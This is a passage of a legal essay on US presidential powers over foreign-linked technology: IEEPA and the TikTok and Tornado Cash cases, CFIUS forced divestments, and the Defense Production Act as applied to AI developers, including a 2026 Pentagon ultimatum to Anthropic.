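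The government argued that an order violates the Berman Amendment only if its object is to regulate informational materials. It said the object of this order was to regulate TikTok's commercial transactions, and that any effect on users' videos was incidental. Beetlestone answered that Congress had rejected this reading in 1988, when it added the word "indirectly". She therefore considered the prohibitions' effects, and found that stopping over 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with each other and with some 600 million users abroad was not tangential.

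She also addressed OFAC's rule about finished materials. The parties had argued about whether a TikTok video "exists" before the user opens the app, but she thought this missed the point, because *Amirnazmi* distinguished custom work from material that circulates widely, and TikTok was a platform for wide circulation. When weighing the parties' interests, she noted that the government described the danger in hypothetical terms, as something China "could" do.

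### The December ruling: purpose and untried alternatives

On 7 December 2020, Nichols suspended all the remaining prohibitions. Beetlestone had already done so, but he ruled anyway because a higher court might lift her injunction at any time. He reached the same result for different reasons (ASIL Insights, 2021).

This time Nichols agreed with the government that "indirectly" implies a purpose. An official indirectly regulates something only if it is among the official's targets and the official reaches it by a roundabout route. Shutting down *The New York Times* for smuggling drugs with its deliveries, he suggested, might not regulate news, but shutting it down to stop Russian propaganda would, even if the government did so by forbidding banks and paper suppliers to serve the paper. To find the target, he read the documents officials had relied on. These listed two goals, stopping Chinese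 propaganda and keeping users' data from China, and the Commerce memorandum defined the data as "text, images, video, and audio", so the government's own documents showed that it was targeting informational materials.

Officials can avoid Nichols's test by leaving propaganda out of the memorandum and basing the order on hacking or espionage. Beetlestone's test is harder to avoid through careful drafting, but it threatens many ordinary sanctions, since freezing a publisher's assets also affects what it publishes. She replied that an asset freeze might affect informational materials so slightly that the exception would not apply. That is sensible, but it leaves courts to decide how large the effect must be for the exception to apply.

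The second ground in December was procedural. Commerce had described TikTok in its own memorandum as an irreducible risk "barring a complete divestiture" by ByteDance, and a sale was then under negotiation. Yet Ross's lawyers conceded that his prohibitions would have taken effect on 12 November even if ByteDance had sold TikTok. An agency that ignores an alternative mentioned in its own recommendation acts arbitrarily under the APA. TikTok had also proposed that Oracle, an American software company, host its data, but Nichols said Ross might not have had to consider that, because it was unclear whether hosting alone would satisfy the government.

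No appeals court decided whether the injunctions were correct. The government appealed all of them, but President Biden withdrew the TikTok and WeChat orders in June 2021 and the parties dropped the cases. Other judges can treat the rulings as persuasive authority but don't have to follow them.

### What changed when Congress acted

Biden kept the 2019 emergency in force. Commerce had used it to set up a standing procedure for reviewing foreign technology, and in 2023 it clarified that the procedure could cover apps. But the procedure was still based on IEEPA, so the same exceptions applied. The Congressional Research Service suggested this was one possible reason Commerce had not blocked any transactions under the procedure by September 2023. Some members of Congress proposed removing the exceptions.

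Congress instead passed a separate law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed in April 2024. It named TikTok and made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. Like Ross's measures, it worked through app stores and hosting companies. But the Act did not depend on IEEPA, so neither exception applied. TikTok could no longer argue that Congress had withheld the power, which left it with only constitutional arguments.

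TikTok lost its challenges to the divestiture law in two courts. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law under heightened scrutiny, and the Supreme Court did the same on 17 January 2025 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), an unsigned opinion without dissent. Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch wrote separately. The main step in the Court's reasoning, according to the Federalist Society's summary, was that the law was content-neutral, and so faced intermediate scrutiny, because it targeted TikTok over China's access to the data of 170 million Americans, not over anything people posted. The Justices then deferred to Congress, which had "determined that divestiture is necessary to address its well-supported national security concerns".

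Beeler had also considered the WeChat ban under intermediate scrutiny, and the government had failed to meet that standard. Ross had assembled that ban in six weeks, with little evidence about WeChat itself, whereas in 2025 the Court was reviewing the considered judgment of Congress. The law also let TikTok avoid a ban through a sale, the alternative Ross had ignored in 2020. And because the Justices relied on data collection, they did not have to treat fear of propaganda as the reason for the law.

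After Congress legislated against TikTok, the executive declined to apply the law. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) recounts that TikTok went dark in the United States that weekend and came back almost at once. Trump took office on 20 January and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He renewed the instruction repeatedly, although Congress had allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was under way. On Justice Jackson's scale this was presidential power at its weakest, since it ran against an explicit statute. But TikTok and the app stores had no reason to sue over a promise not to prosecute them.

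TikTok signed an agreement for an American joint venture in December 2025 and completed the deal in January 2026. Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake led the new owners, and ByteDance kept a stake just under the legal limit of 20%. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) argued that the deal made the main problems critics saw in TikTok significantly worse. In August 2026 the White House lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices, and the Justice Department took the position that the app now operated independently of ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026).

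### Tornado Cash: code without an owner

The Treasury's case against Tornado Cash tested a different part of IEEPA. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a tool that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users of the Ethereum blockchain deposit coins into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that they made a deposit without revealing which one. The pools run on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that execute automatically when they receive a valid instruction.

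In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up the ability to change its main pool contracts, after more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in the cryptographic procedure that set them up. This made the contracts what lawyers call immutable, meaning that nobody could alter them, switch them off or stop anyone from using them.

On 8 August 2022 OFAC added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, including the blockchain addresses of its smart contracts. The Treasury said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, some of it stolen by North Korean hackers. This was the first time OFAC had listed self-executing code. It had sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io, three months earlier, but Blender took custody of its customers' coins. Any American who used Tornado Cash now risked IEEPA's penalties, even for an innocent purpose such as keeping a salary or donation private.

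Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A federal judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury in 2023. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, in an opinion by Judge Don Willett.

IEEPA does not define "property", so the panel used the word's ordinary meaning, and after *Loper Bright* it owed OFAC's reading no deference. It held that property is something a person can own, and that ownership includes the right to exclude others. Nobody can exclude anyone from an immutable smart contract, so the North Korean hackers could still use the pools after OFAC imposed the sanctions.

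As a fallback, the government relied on OFAC's own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services. The court rejected that argument too. It reasoned that a contract needs at least two parties who agree, and these programs had no second party. The government compared them to a vending machine, which makes an enforceable offer to anyone who puts in a coin, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. The court also said the code was not a service, since a service involves human effort and the code was closer to a tool that people use.

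The ruling covered only the immutable contracts. It left OFAC free to sanction people who use or run a mixer, and any contract that someone still controls. Willett acknowledged that Congress wrote IEEPA long before such software existed, but left it to Congress to update the law.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025 and argued that this ended the case. The trial judge disagreed and the next month issued a final judgment that declared the designation unlawful and barred its enforcement. This mattered to the plaintiffs because an agency can reimpose a sanction it has withdrawn. The judgment did not protect the developers, whom the Justice Department had charged personally. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering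 and sanctions evasion.

### Model weights under the same two tests

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish them as files that anyone can download, copy and modify. An IEEPA order against a foreign developer's published weights would run into both of the limits that stopped the earlier orders.

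The argument for treating published weights as informational materials is that the exception is broad. It protects information in any format, and its open-ended list of examples includes CD-ROMs. Congress stated in the 1994 conference report that it wanted to protect transactions "without regard to the type of information". This reading is also consistent with *Amirnazmi*, because everyone downloads the same finished file. A model adapted to one foreign customer's needs looks more like the custom work that the government may restrict.

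The argument against applying the exception to model weights begins with the courts' reasoning in 2020. Judges Nichols and Beetlestone compared TikTok's content with the items on the exception's list and easily matched it to films, photographs and news. Weights fit the list less obviously because nobody reads or watches them. Even if they qualify, the exception does not cover some exports that the government controls under other statutes, so a valid export control could remove the protection for weights leaving the country, but not for weights coming in from abroad.

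An order against imported model weights would also revive the two judges' disagreement. If weights are informational materials, both tests would count against officials who banned an open Chinese model because its answers repeated party propaganda. If officials instead banned it because they feared hidden flaws in the code it writes, Nichols's test would probably allow the ban, while the result under Beetlestone's would depend on how much the ban interfered with the exchange of information.

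A model that people use only through a developer's website is a weaker candidate for IEEPA's informational materials exemption. The developer produces each answer for a particular user, on request, so OFAC's rule about unfinished and custom material fits the model better than it fitted TikTok. However, Nichols held in December 2020 that the rule went too far in denying protection to all services that help to create information, regardless of the regulators' aim. The exception for personal communications is also hard to apply. Nichols protected TikTok messages because the value went to the carrier and did not pass between the people talking. When a subscriber pays for a chatbot's replies, the company is arguably either the carrier or the other party to the conversation.

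*Van Loon* partly supports the argument that published weights are not property under IEEPA. The Fifth Circuit looked for a right to exclude others, and once thousands of people have downloaded a file, the developer cannot recall it or stop anyone from running it. But unlike Tornado Cash's pools, which nobody can remove from their shared ledger, weights exist as separate copies on particular machines, whose owners can delete or alter them and keep other people out. Many developers also publish under a licence that reserves some rights, and OFAC's definition of property covers copyrights and other intangible interests. A foreign developer that keeps such rights therefore has a property interest that IEEPA can reach, even if it can no longer control the copies.

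Instead of restricting the file itself, the government could also restrict related transactions, such as payments to the developer, cloud hosting or technical support, each of which involves an identifiable person. IEEPA would be harder to apply to an American developer's weights, because it requires a foreign interest in the property. Officials would have to find one in the firm's investors or customers, or use a statute written for exports.

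## CFIUS and forced divestment

An IEEPA order applies only where there is a foreign interest in property. Under the foreign-investment statute, the President can act directly against a foreign owner and force it to sell. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) prepares these decisions. The Treasury chairs it, and the other members include the Defense, State, Commerce and Homeland Security departments. President Ford set up the committee in 1975 to monitor foreign investment, and for its first thirteen years it had no power to stop a deal.

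### How a review works

Most reviews begin when the buyer and the American company file either a full notice or a short declaration with CFIUS, which assesses declarations within 30 days. In 2025 it received 207 notices and 140 declarations, according to Reed Smith's *CFIUS annual report for 2025* (2026). Filing is voluntary for most deals, but Congress has made it mandatory for some that involve critical technology or a large foreign-government stake. If nobody files, CFIUS can open a review itself. Companies file voluntarily mainly to protect their deals from later challenge. The government can rarely reopen a deal it has cleared, but it can undo an unfiled one at any time, according to Hunton's *Federal Court Affirms Broad, Largely Unreviewable Presidential Powers to Force Divestment*.

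Once CFIUS accepts a notice, it has 45 days for a first review, which draws on a threat analysis from the Director of National Intelligence. If a risk remains, it has another 45 days to investigate. During either stage it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, a contract that sets conditions such as keeping the foreign owner's staff away from customer data. In 2025, 12% of notices involved mitigation, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026). If the committee thinks no conditions would be enough, it reports to the President, who has 15 days to decide.

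Few CFIUS cases reach the President. Companies that expect a bad recommendation usually drop the deal, because a presidential order would publicly label them a security threat. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, counted 168 investigations between 2008 and 2012. The parties withdrew during 38 of them, and the President decided only one.

To issue an order, the President must find that the foreign owner might threaten national security and that other laws are inadequate, but need not declare an emergency. Congress barred courts from reviewing the order or these findings.

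### Control, and the 2018 reform

For thirty years CFIUS could review a deal only if it might give a foreign person control of an American business. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether exercised or not exercised". No fixed percentage of shares determines control. According to North American Windpower's *Wind Developer Ralls Corp. vs. U.S. Government*, an investor who can appoint and dismiss officers or choose new lines of business probably has control, and a side agreement can give it to a minority shareholder. A right to veto the sale of the whole company does not count as control.

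In 2018 Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which extended CFIUS reviews to some stakes that fall short of control. The law covers such a stake only if the American company makes critical technology, runs critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain something beyond a financial return, such as a board seat, access to technical information that is not public, or a say in decisions about the technology or data. Under the U.S. Code (2018), a change in an existing investor's rights or a deal designed to evade the rules can also trigger a review.

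Some of these terms are narrower than they sound. "Critical technologies" are largely those the government already controls for export, so a product does not qualify just because it is advanced or important. For most kinds of personal data, the regulations cover businesses that hold records on more than a million people or target products at government personnel.

### The 1988 law and a 22-year gap

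Congress gave the President the power to block foreign takeovers in 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, an American chipmaker. President George H. W. Bush first used it in February 1990. CATIC, a Chinese state-owned aerospace company, had just bought MAMCO, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts. Bush gave CATIC three months to sell, and the company did not sue.

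No President issued another such order until 2012. This long disuse did not give companies an argument like the one importers made against the IEEPA tariffs, because Congress had expressly granted the power to block and undo deals. But it meant that no court had ruled on how the government must treat a company during a review, so the next company to receive an order could be the first to raise that question.

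### Ralls

Ralls was a Delaware company owned by two Chinese nationals with senior jobs at or connected to Sany, a Chinese wind turbine manufacturer. In March 2012 it bought four American companies that planned wind farms in Oregon. One site was inside airspace that the Navy restricts for training and bombing practice, and the other three were within seven miles of it. Ralls moved the first site at the Navy's request, but it remained inside the restricted area. The government later conceded that foreigners owned other turbines nearby.

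Ralls filed a notice in June, after the purchase, at CFIUS's suggestion. On 25 July the committee ordered it to stop building and stay off the sites. A week later it also forbade Ralls to sell the companies without first removing everything from the sites, including concrete foundations, and giving CFIUS a chance to object to the buyer. On 28 September President Obama ordered Ralls to clear the sites within 14 days and sell the companies within 90 days. Neither CFIUS nor Obama told Ralls what evidence they had relied on. The *Statement from the Treasury Department on the President's Decision Regarding Ralls Corporation* said that the decision set no precedent for other Chinese investments.

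A trial judge dismissed Ralls's suit, but the D.C. Circuit reversed in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). The government first argued that the statute's bar on judicial review covered everything the President did under it, including his choice not to explain himself. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson answered that such a bar excludes constitutional claims only if there is clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant it to, and she found none in the text or the legislative history. She also rejected the argument that the case raised a political question unfit for judges. Ralls wanted to see the evidence and respond to it before the President decided, and courts regularly rule on that kind of issue. It was not asking the court to decide whether its wind farms were dangerous.

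The government also argued that Ralls had no constitutionally protected property because it had bought the companies knowing that a President might undo the purchase. The trial judge had agreed. But the appeals court held that Ralls had full ownership under Oregon law from the day the deal closed, and that the government cannot weaken property rights by announcing that it may take them away. The court also held that Ralls had not given up its rights by failing to file with CFIUS before closing, because CFIUS's own rules let companies file before or after.

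The government argued that Ralls had received enough process because it had submitted a 25-page notice, answered questions and given a presentation. The court disagreed, because Ralls had never known which concerns it needed to address. Drawing on its rulings on groups that the State Department designates as terrorist organisations, it held that a company must receive notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The government need not disclose classified evidence, and the President need not reveal his thinking. The court called the lack of these protections a "clear constitutional violation" but acknowledged that better procedure might not have changed the outcome.

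Ralls had also claimed that Obama's order exceeded the statute. The trial judge held that Congress had barred that claim, and Ralls did not appeal the point. TikTok and the Tornado Cash users beat IEEPA orders with this kind of argument, so a company facing a CFIUS order may be unable to use its strongest argument.

### What Ralls won in practice

On remand, the trial court ordered CFIUS to hand over its unclassified material, list anything it withheld as privileged, accept a written reply from Ralls and make a new recommendation. Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* says this was unlikely to help Ralls much. That is fair, since the classified evidence could still decide the matter. The order to sell stayed in force, and the court refused to let Ralls sell its interest, worth $6 million, for $50,000.

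The two sides settled in November 2015. Ralls still had to give up the wind farms, but it could sell them to a buyer the government had previously rejected (Welitzkin, 2015, *Lawsuit settlement seen as unlikely to affect CFIUS*). It could also keep using Sany turbines in its other American projects, in Colorado and Texas (Martin, 2015, *CFIUS*). Neither side disclosed whether the government paid anything.

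Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* suggests why the government settled a case it might well have won on remand. CFIUS had begun issuing orders during reviews without the President, and many lawyers who dealt with the committee doubted it had the authority. The statute let CFIUS "impose" conditions, but no court had ruled on how far that power extended. The D.C. Circuit had revived Ralls's challenge to the orders because they expire too quickly for any company to finish a lawsuit against them. The settlement avoided a ruling, and CFIUS could still threaten such orders in negotiations.

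Companies under review have learned more about CFIUS's concerns since *Ralls*. In 2024 CFIUS set out its concerns about Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel in a 17-page letter, and the companies replied with about a hundred pages. But the protection is strongest for a buyer who has already closed the deal, because that buyer owns the acquired property. Wakeman noted that this creates an odd incentive to buy first and file with CFIUS later, which can improve a company's position in court but risks a forced sale.

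### Qualcomm, Grindr and TikTok

In March 2018, President Trump blocked Broadcom's takeover of Qualcomm before the companies had signed a deal. Broadcom, a chipmaker then based in Singapore, had offered about $117 billion for Qualcomm, an American rival. When Qualcomm's board refused, Broadcom nominated its own candidates for the board. Qualcomm quietly asked CFIUS to intervene. Two days before the scheduled shareholder vote, the committee ordered Qualcomm to postpone the meeting for 30 days. The Ralls settlement had prevented a court from ruling on this kind of interim order.

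A week later Trump prohibited the takeover and disqualified Broadcom's candidates. The statute covers proposed takeovers, so the lack of a contract did not matter. The theory of harm was new. The Treasury feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending and let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, dominate 5G wireless technology, a concern that did not require accusing Broadcom of spying or disloyalty. Broadcom dropped the bid two days later and moved its legal home to the United States within weeks. That autumn it bought CA Technologies, an American software company, for nearly $19 billion, and did not need CFIUS approval because it was now an American buyer.

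CFIUS forced the sale of Grindr without a public order. Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought the gay dating app in two steps between 2016 and 2018 without notifying CFIUS. Grindr held its users' locations, private messages and, for some, HIV status, which a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail. CFIUS told Kunlun that its ownership was a risk, and in 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell without suing. It had paid about $245 million and received about $608 million in 2020, so a forced sale need not lose money if the seller gets enough time.

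President Trump's TikTok order of 14 August 2020 rested on ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, a lip-synching app with many American users. ByteDance had never filed the purchase with CFIUS, and it later merged the app into TikTok. The order gave ByteDance 90 days to sell everything that supported TikTok in the United States, along with the data of American users. ByteDance argued in the D.C. Circuit that TikTok was largely its own creation, so an order about Musical.ly could not justify the sale of the whole business. The objection was serious because the power reaches far beyond the original deal if a small acquisition can expose to forced sale everything the buyer later builds around it.

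The court never ruled on ByteDance's challenge to the divestment order. The government let the divestment deadline pass, and the Biden administration asked the judges to put the case on hold while the two sides negotiated. ByteDance offered a long draft security agreement in 2022, but the government found it inadequate. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law, which the Supreme Court upheld.

### Nippon Steel and the golden share

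Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for about $14 billion. President Biden publicly opposed the deal three months later, in an election year and with the steelworkers' union against it. CFIUS members could not agree on a recommendation, and Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. The review had lasted nine months, according to Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, US Government Approves Nippon Steel's Proposed Acquisition*.

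Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel sued within days of Biden's order blocking their merger. They argued that he had made up his mind for political reasons before CFIUS finished its review, making the review a sham and denying them due process. *Ralls* had established a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. The companies also wanted a right to a decision-maker who had not prejudged the case, which would have limited the President much more.

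No judge ruled on the question. Trump, who had opposed the deal as a candidate, ordered a new review in April 2025, and the litigation paused. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* explains that Biden's order had reserved the President's authority to issue further orders, and Trump relied on that clause. On 13 June he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a security agreement. S&P Global's *Trump approves Nippon Steel's takeover of US Steel* (2025) reports that they promised to invest $11 billion by 2028. They also gave the government a single "golden share" with veto rights over decisions including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad and closing plants. The companies closed the deal on 18 June and dropped their suit.

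The lawsuit probably mattered less than the change of President, but it kept the bid alive until a President was willing to bargain. In return, the government gained lasting influence over an American manufacturer. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* prohibits the purchase unless the companies sign the agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter", so a breach would revive the ban. In September 2025 U.S. Steel abandoned a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the Commerce Secretary warned that Trump would use the golden share to prevent it.

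Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) expects that officials may use the device again in high-profile deals involving critical supply chains or symbolic American assets. The government has also acquired stakes in companies in other ways. By November 2026 it held stakes in 41 private businesses, including Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026).

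### The orders of 2025 and 2026

The most recent order concerned a $2.92 million deal. HieFo, a Delaware company, bought the chip business of EMCORE, an American manufacturer, in April 2024, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026). On 2 January 2026 Trump found credible evidence that a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo, and gave the company 180 days to sell the business. The stated risks were the loss of sensitive technology and disruption to the supply of indium phosphide chips, which fibre-optic equipment uses to send data as light. Paul, Weiss' *Order Requires Chinese Acquirer to Divest From US Technology Company* notes that HieFo had never filed the deal with CFIUS.

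In July 2025 Trump ordered Suirui, a Chinese company, to sell Jupiter Systems, an American video communications firm it had bought about five years earlier. Cleary Gottlieb counted this as only the tenth presidential order to follow a CFIUS review. Suirui had to certify its compliance every week. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued to force the sale, the first suit of its kind, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Sues to Enforce President Trump's Order*. Congress had authorized such suits in 1988, so this was the first use of a dormant power. Until then the government had relied on companies to obey or, in ByteDance's case, had let the deadline lapse.

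### Foreign stakes in an AI laboratory

Foreign money is common in American AI laboratories. SoftBank of Japan is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have bought into Anthropic. CFIUS could review any purchase that gave such an investor control, whatever the laboratory makes. A fund that holds a smaller stake without a board seat, technical access or a say in how the company handles its models or data probably falls outside the statute. If it later gains any of those rights, the change may bring it within the statute, but only if the laboratory is a type of business in which the statute covers non-controlling investments.

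A laboratory that runs a popular chatbot probably qualifies through its users' data, since it has millions of users and people tell chatbots about their health and finances. It is less certain to qualify through its technology, because the definition depends on the export control lists. A private letter requiring one laboratory to get a licence for one model does not obviously put that model on a list.

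If CFIUS found a risk, the President could make the investor sell its stake. The committee could also impose conditions on any party to the deal, including the laboratory. After the U.S. Steel deal, those conditions might include a government veto over corporate decisions. But the laboratory could usually avoid them by turning the investor away, at least before the deal closed, because it had many other willing funders. U.S. Steel had less choice because it wanted to be bought.

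The conditions must also address a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction", as *Ralls* quotes the statute. The danger a model would pose in anyone's hands is not such a risk. Without a foreign investor there is no transaction to review, so neither CFIUS nor the President can use this statute to restrict a laboratory owned only by Americans, however dangerous its models seem. Where there is a foreign stake, a President might try to use it as a pretext for wider demands, and the bar on judicial review would make that hard to challenge.

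## The Defense Production Act and the power to compel a firm

The foreign-investment statute is one section of the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, and the rest of the act applies even when no foreign investor is involved. Officials use it every day to make American companies fill government orders first. Some also think it lets them make a company accept work it doesn't do. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. No official had previously tried to use the act to force an AI developer to sell.

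### What is left of the 1950 law

The original Act had seven titles, but Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those four had allowed the government to requisition property, cap wages and prices, settle labour disputes and control consumer and property loans. The Act therefore no longer contains the requisition power that Truman chose not to use when he seized the steel mills.

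Title I, which survived, contains the powers to compel firms. Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains miscellaneous provisions, including the Act's definitions and its power to demand information. The definition of national defence, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), covers military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that the armed forces use easily meets this definition.

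### Priority orders and allocation

A priority order, which officials call a rated order, is an ordinary purchase order with a code on it. The supplier must accept it, schedule it ahead of unrated work when the two conflict, and put the same code on what it buys from its own suppliers. The only finding the statute requires is that the President, or an official acting for him, "deems" the order necessary or appropriate for national defence.

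The same sentence of the statute also grants two broader powers. The President may require any company he finds capable of performing a contract to accept and perform it. He may also allocate goods, services and industrial capacity "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Allocation lets him decide who gets a scarce resource, while priority only lets him decide who gets it first.

Congress set a stricter test for using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The President must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to civilian buyers. The statute requires these findings only for control of the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition on all of Title I. The Pentagon could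 hardly make them for every rated order it places.

A company can refuse a rated order only on grounds listed in the Commerce Department's regulations. It may turn down a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. It may not charge more or set different terms for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. Even when a company has grounds to refuse, Commerce can direct it to accept the order.

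Wilful refusal to comply is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large company, so the prison term and the government's right to ask a federal court to enforce compliance matter more. A company that complies is not liable for damages for anything it does or fails to do as a result, even if a court later finds the government's order invalid. This lets a supplier break promises to other customers with little legal risk.

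### Routine powers and unused ones

At the start of 2020 the priority power was far from dormant. The Pentagon was rating roughly 300,000 orders a year, for software and IT services as well as hardware, and few suppliers thought of the ratings as coercion. Title III funding and the Commerce Department's Title VII surveys of defence suppliers were also routine.

The government had hardly used its allocation power since the Korean War, when officials rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has documented this disuse. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, quotes his remark that the broad wording is the kind "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The government had also rarely compelled firms to accept contracts.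 It did so in January 2001, when the Energy Department made gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility that was running out of money.

The federal government revived both powers during the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used allocation to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. In the best-known order of that spring, on 27 March, President Trump told his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors "accept, perform, and prioritize" contracts for ventilators, which the company had never made.

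General Motors had already agreed to build ventilators with Ventec, a small manufacturer that owned the design, and was preparing a factory in Indiana when Trump signed the order. The company and the government were disagreeing about price and speed. On 8 April the health department announced a rated contract of $489 million for 30,000 machines, and the company delivered them by the end of the summer. General Motors never argued that the government lacked the power to force a company to make a new product, so the episode shows that a big manufacturer will cooperate in an emergency but does not settle the legal question. Government lawyers would surely still cite the order as a precedent.

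### The case law

The leading decision is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), and the government was not a party to it. Most of the roughly one hundred jets Eastern had ordered arrived late during the Vietnam War. The manufacturer blamed the military, which had received priority for engines, parts and skilled workers. Officials had often pressed suppliers by telephone and in meetings, a method known as jawboning, rather than issuing formal orders. They could invoke the Act if anyone refused. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million.

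The Fifth Circuit reversed. It read the priority power broadly and held that informal pressure of this kind could be a legitimate way to carry out the Act's policy, so a manufacturer that gave way to it could use that as a defence against its civilian customers. The court did not decide what happens to a company that refuses. If anything, the ruling makes refusal less attractive, because a company that yields to a phone call may have a legal excuse to give its other customers.

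The Supreme Court limited that protection in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military settled with veterans who said it made them ill, then sought repayment from the government, arguing that it had compelled production under the Act. The Court held that the Act gives a company a defence against claims but doesn't promise to reimburse one that pays anyway. After the pandemic, some employers tried to use the Act in a similar way. The meat company Tyson, facing suits over workers who died of Covid-19, pointed to an April 2020 presidential order about meat plants, but the Fifth Circuit found in 2022 that the government had encouraged but not directed Tyson to stay open.

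An older ruling, *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), comes closer to compulsion. The Supreme Court upheld an order that cut off a fuel dealer's supplies after it broke wartime rationing rules. The order rested on a 1942 law that let the President allocate scarce goods, in words almost identical to the allocation clause in today's Act. Government lawyers can cite the case to argue that "upon such conditions" has a broad meaning. But the Court accepted the order because it served the rationing system, and warned that officials could not use allocation to add punishments that Congress had not prescribed. The 1942 law also applied only where defence needs would cause a shortage. Congress left that condition out of the clause in 1950, which helps the government, although a judge might still read "allocate" with rationing in mind.

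None of these companies refused an order under the 1950 Act and then asked a court whether the government could issue it. Seventy-six years after Congress passed the Act, no appeals court has decided whether the government can make an unwilling company supply something new, or supply its usual product on terms it rejects.

### The 2023 reporting order

The government first applied the Act to AI developers through Title VII, the milder part. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies that were training very large models or planning to. The companies had to report their training runs, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

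Biden's order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations for training a model, and a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. No model released by then was thought to exceed the main threshold, so that threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

Commerce ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. A company would have to report each quarter if it had done a training run above 10^26 operations, planned to do one within six months, or had acquired a computing cluster above a set size. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than about fifteen companies.

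The legal case for the reports was decent. The President may demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, and Congress had added that this covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce had run such studies for decades, but most were one-time surveys of what an industry could make. The 2024 rule would have required standing reports on the plans and safety tests of particular companies. A critic could fairly ask whether the purpose was still to measure the country's capacity for defence or was now to regulate a civilian technology. After *Loper Bright*, a court would have decided that question without deferring to Commerce.

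No company sued, so no court ruled. A proposed rule is not final action, so companies had nothing to challenge while Commerce considered comments. They also had little reason to fight. The leading laboratories had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks, and the Act requires officials to keep most of what they collect confidential. Answering a questionnaire also cost less than suing Commerce, which licenses exports. Republicans attacked the order as overreach, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finished the rule.

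The episode set a precedent of sorts. As Rozenshtein points out, an AI company will now find it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. He also stresses that demanding a company's product goes far beyond demanding reports.

### The threat of February 2026

Anthropic had sold Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum requiring all the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On Tuesday 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until Friday to agree. He warned that he might otherwise use the Act to obtain Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

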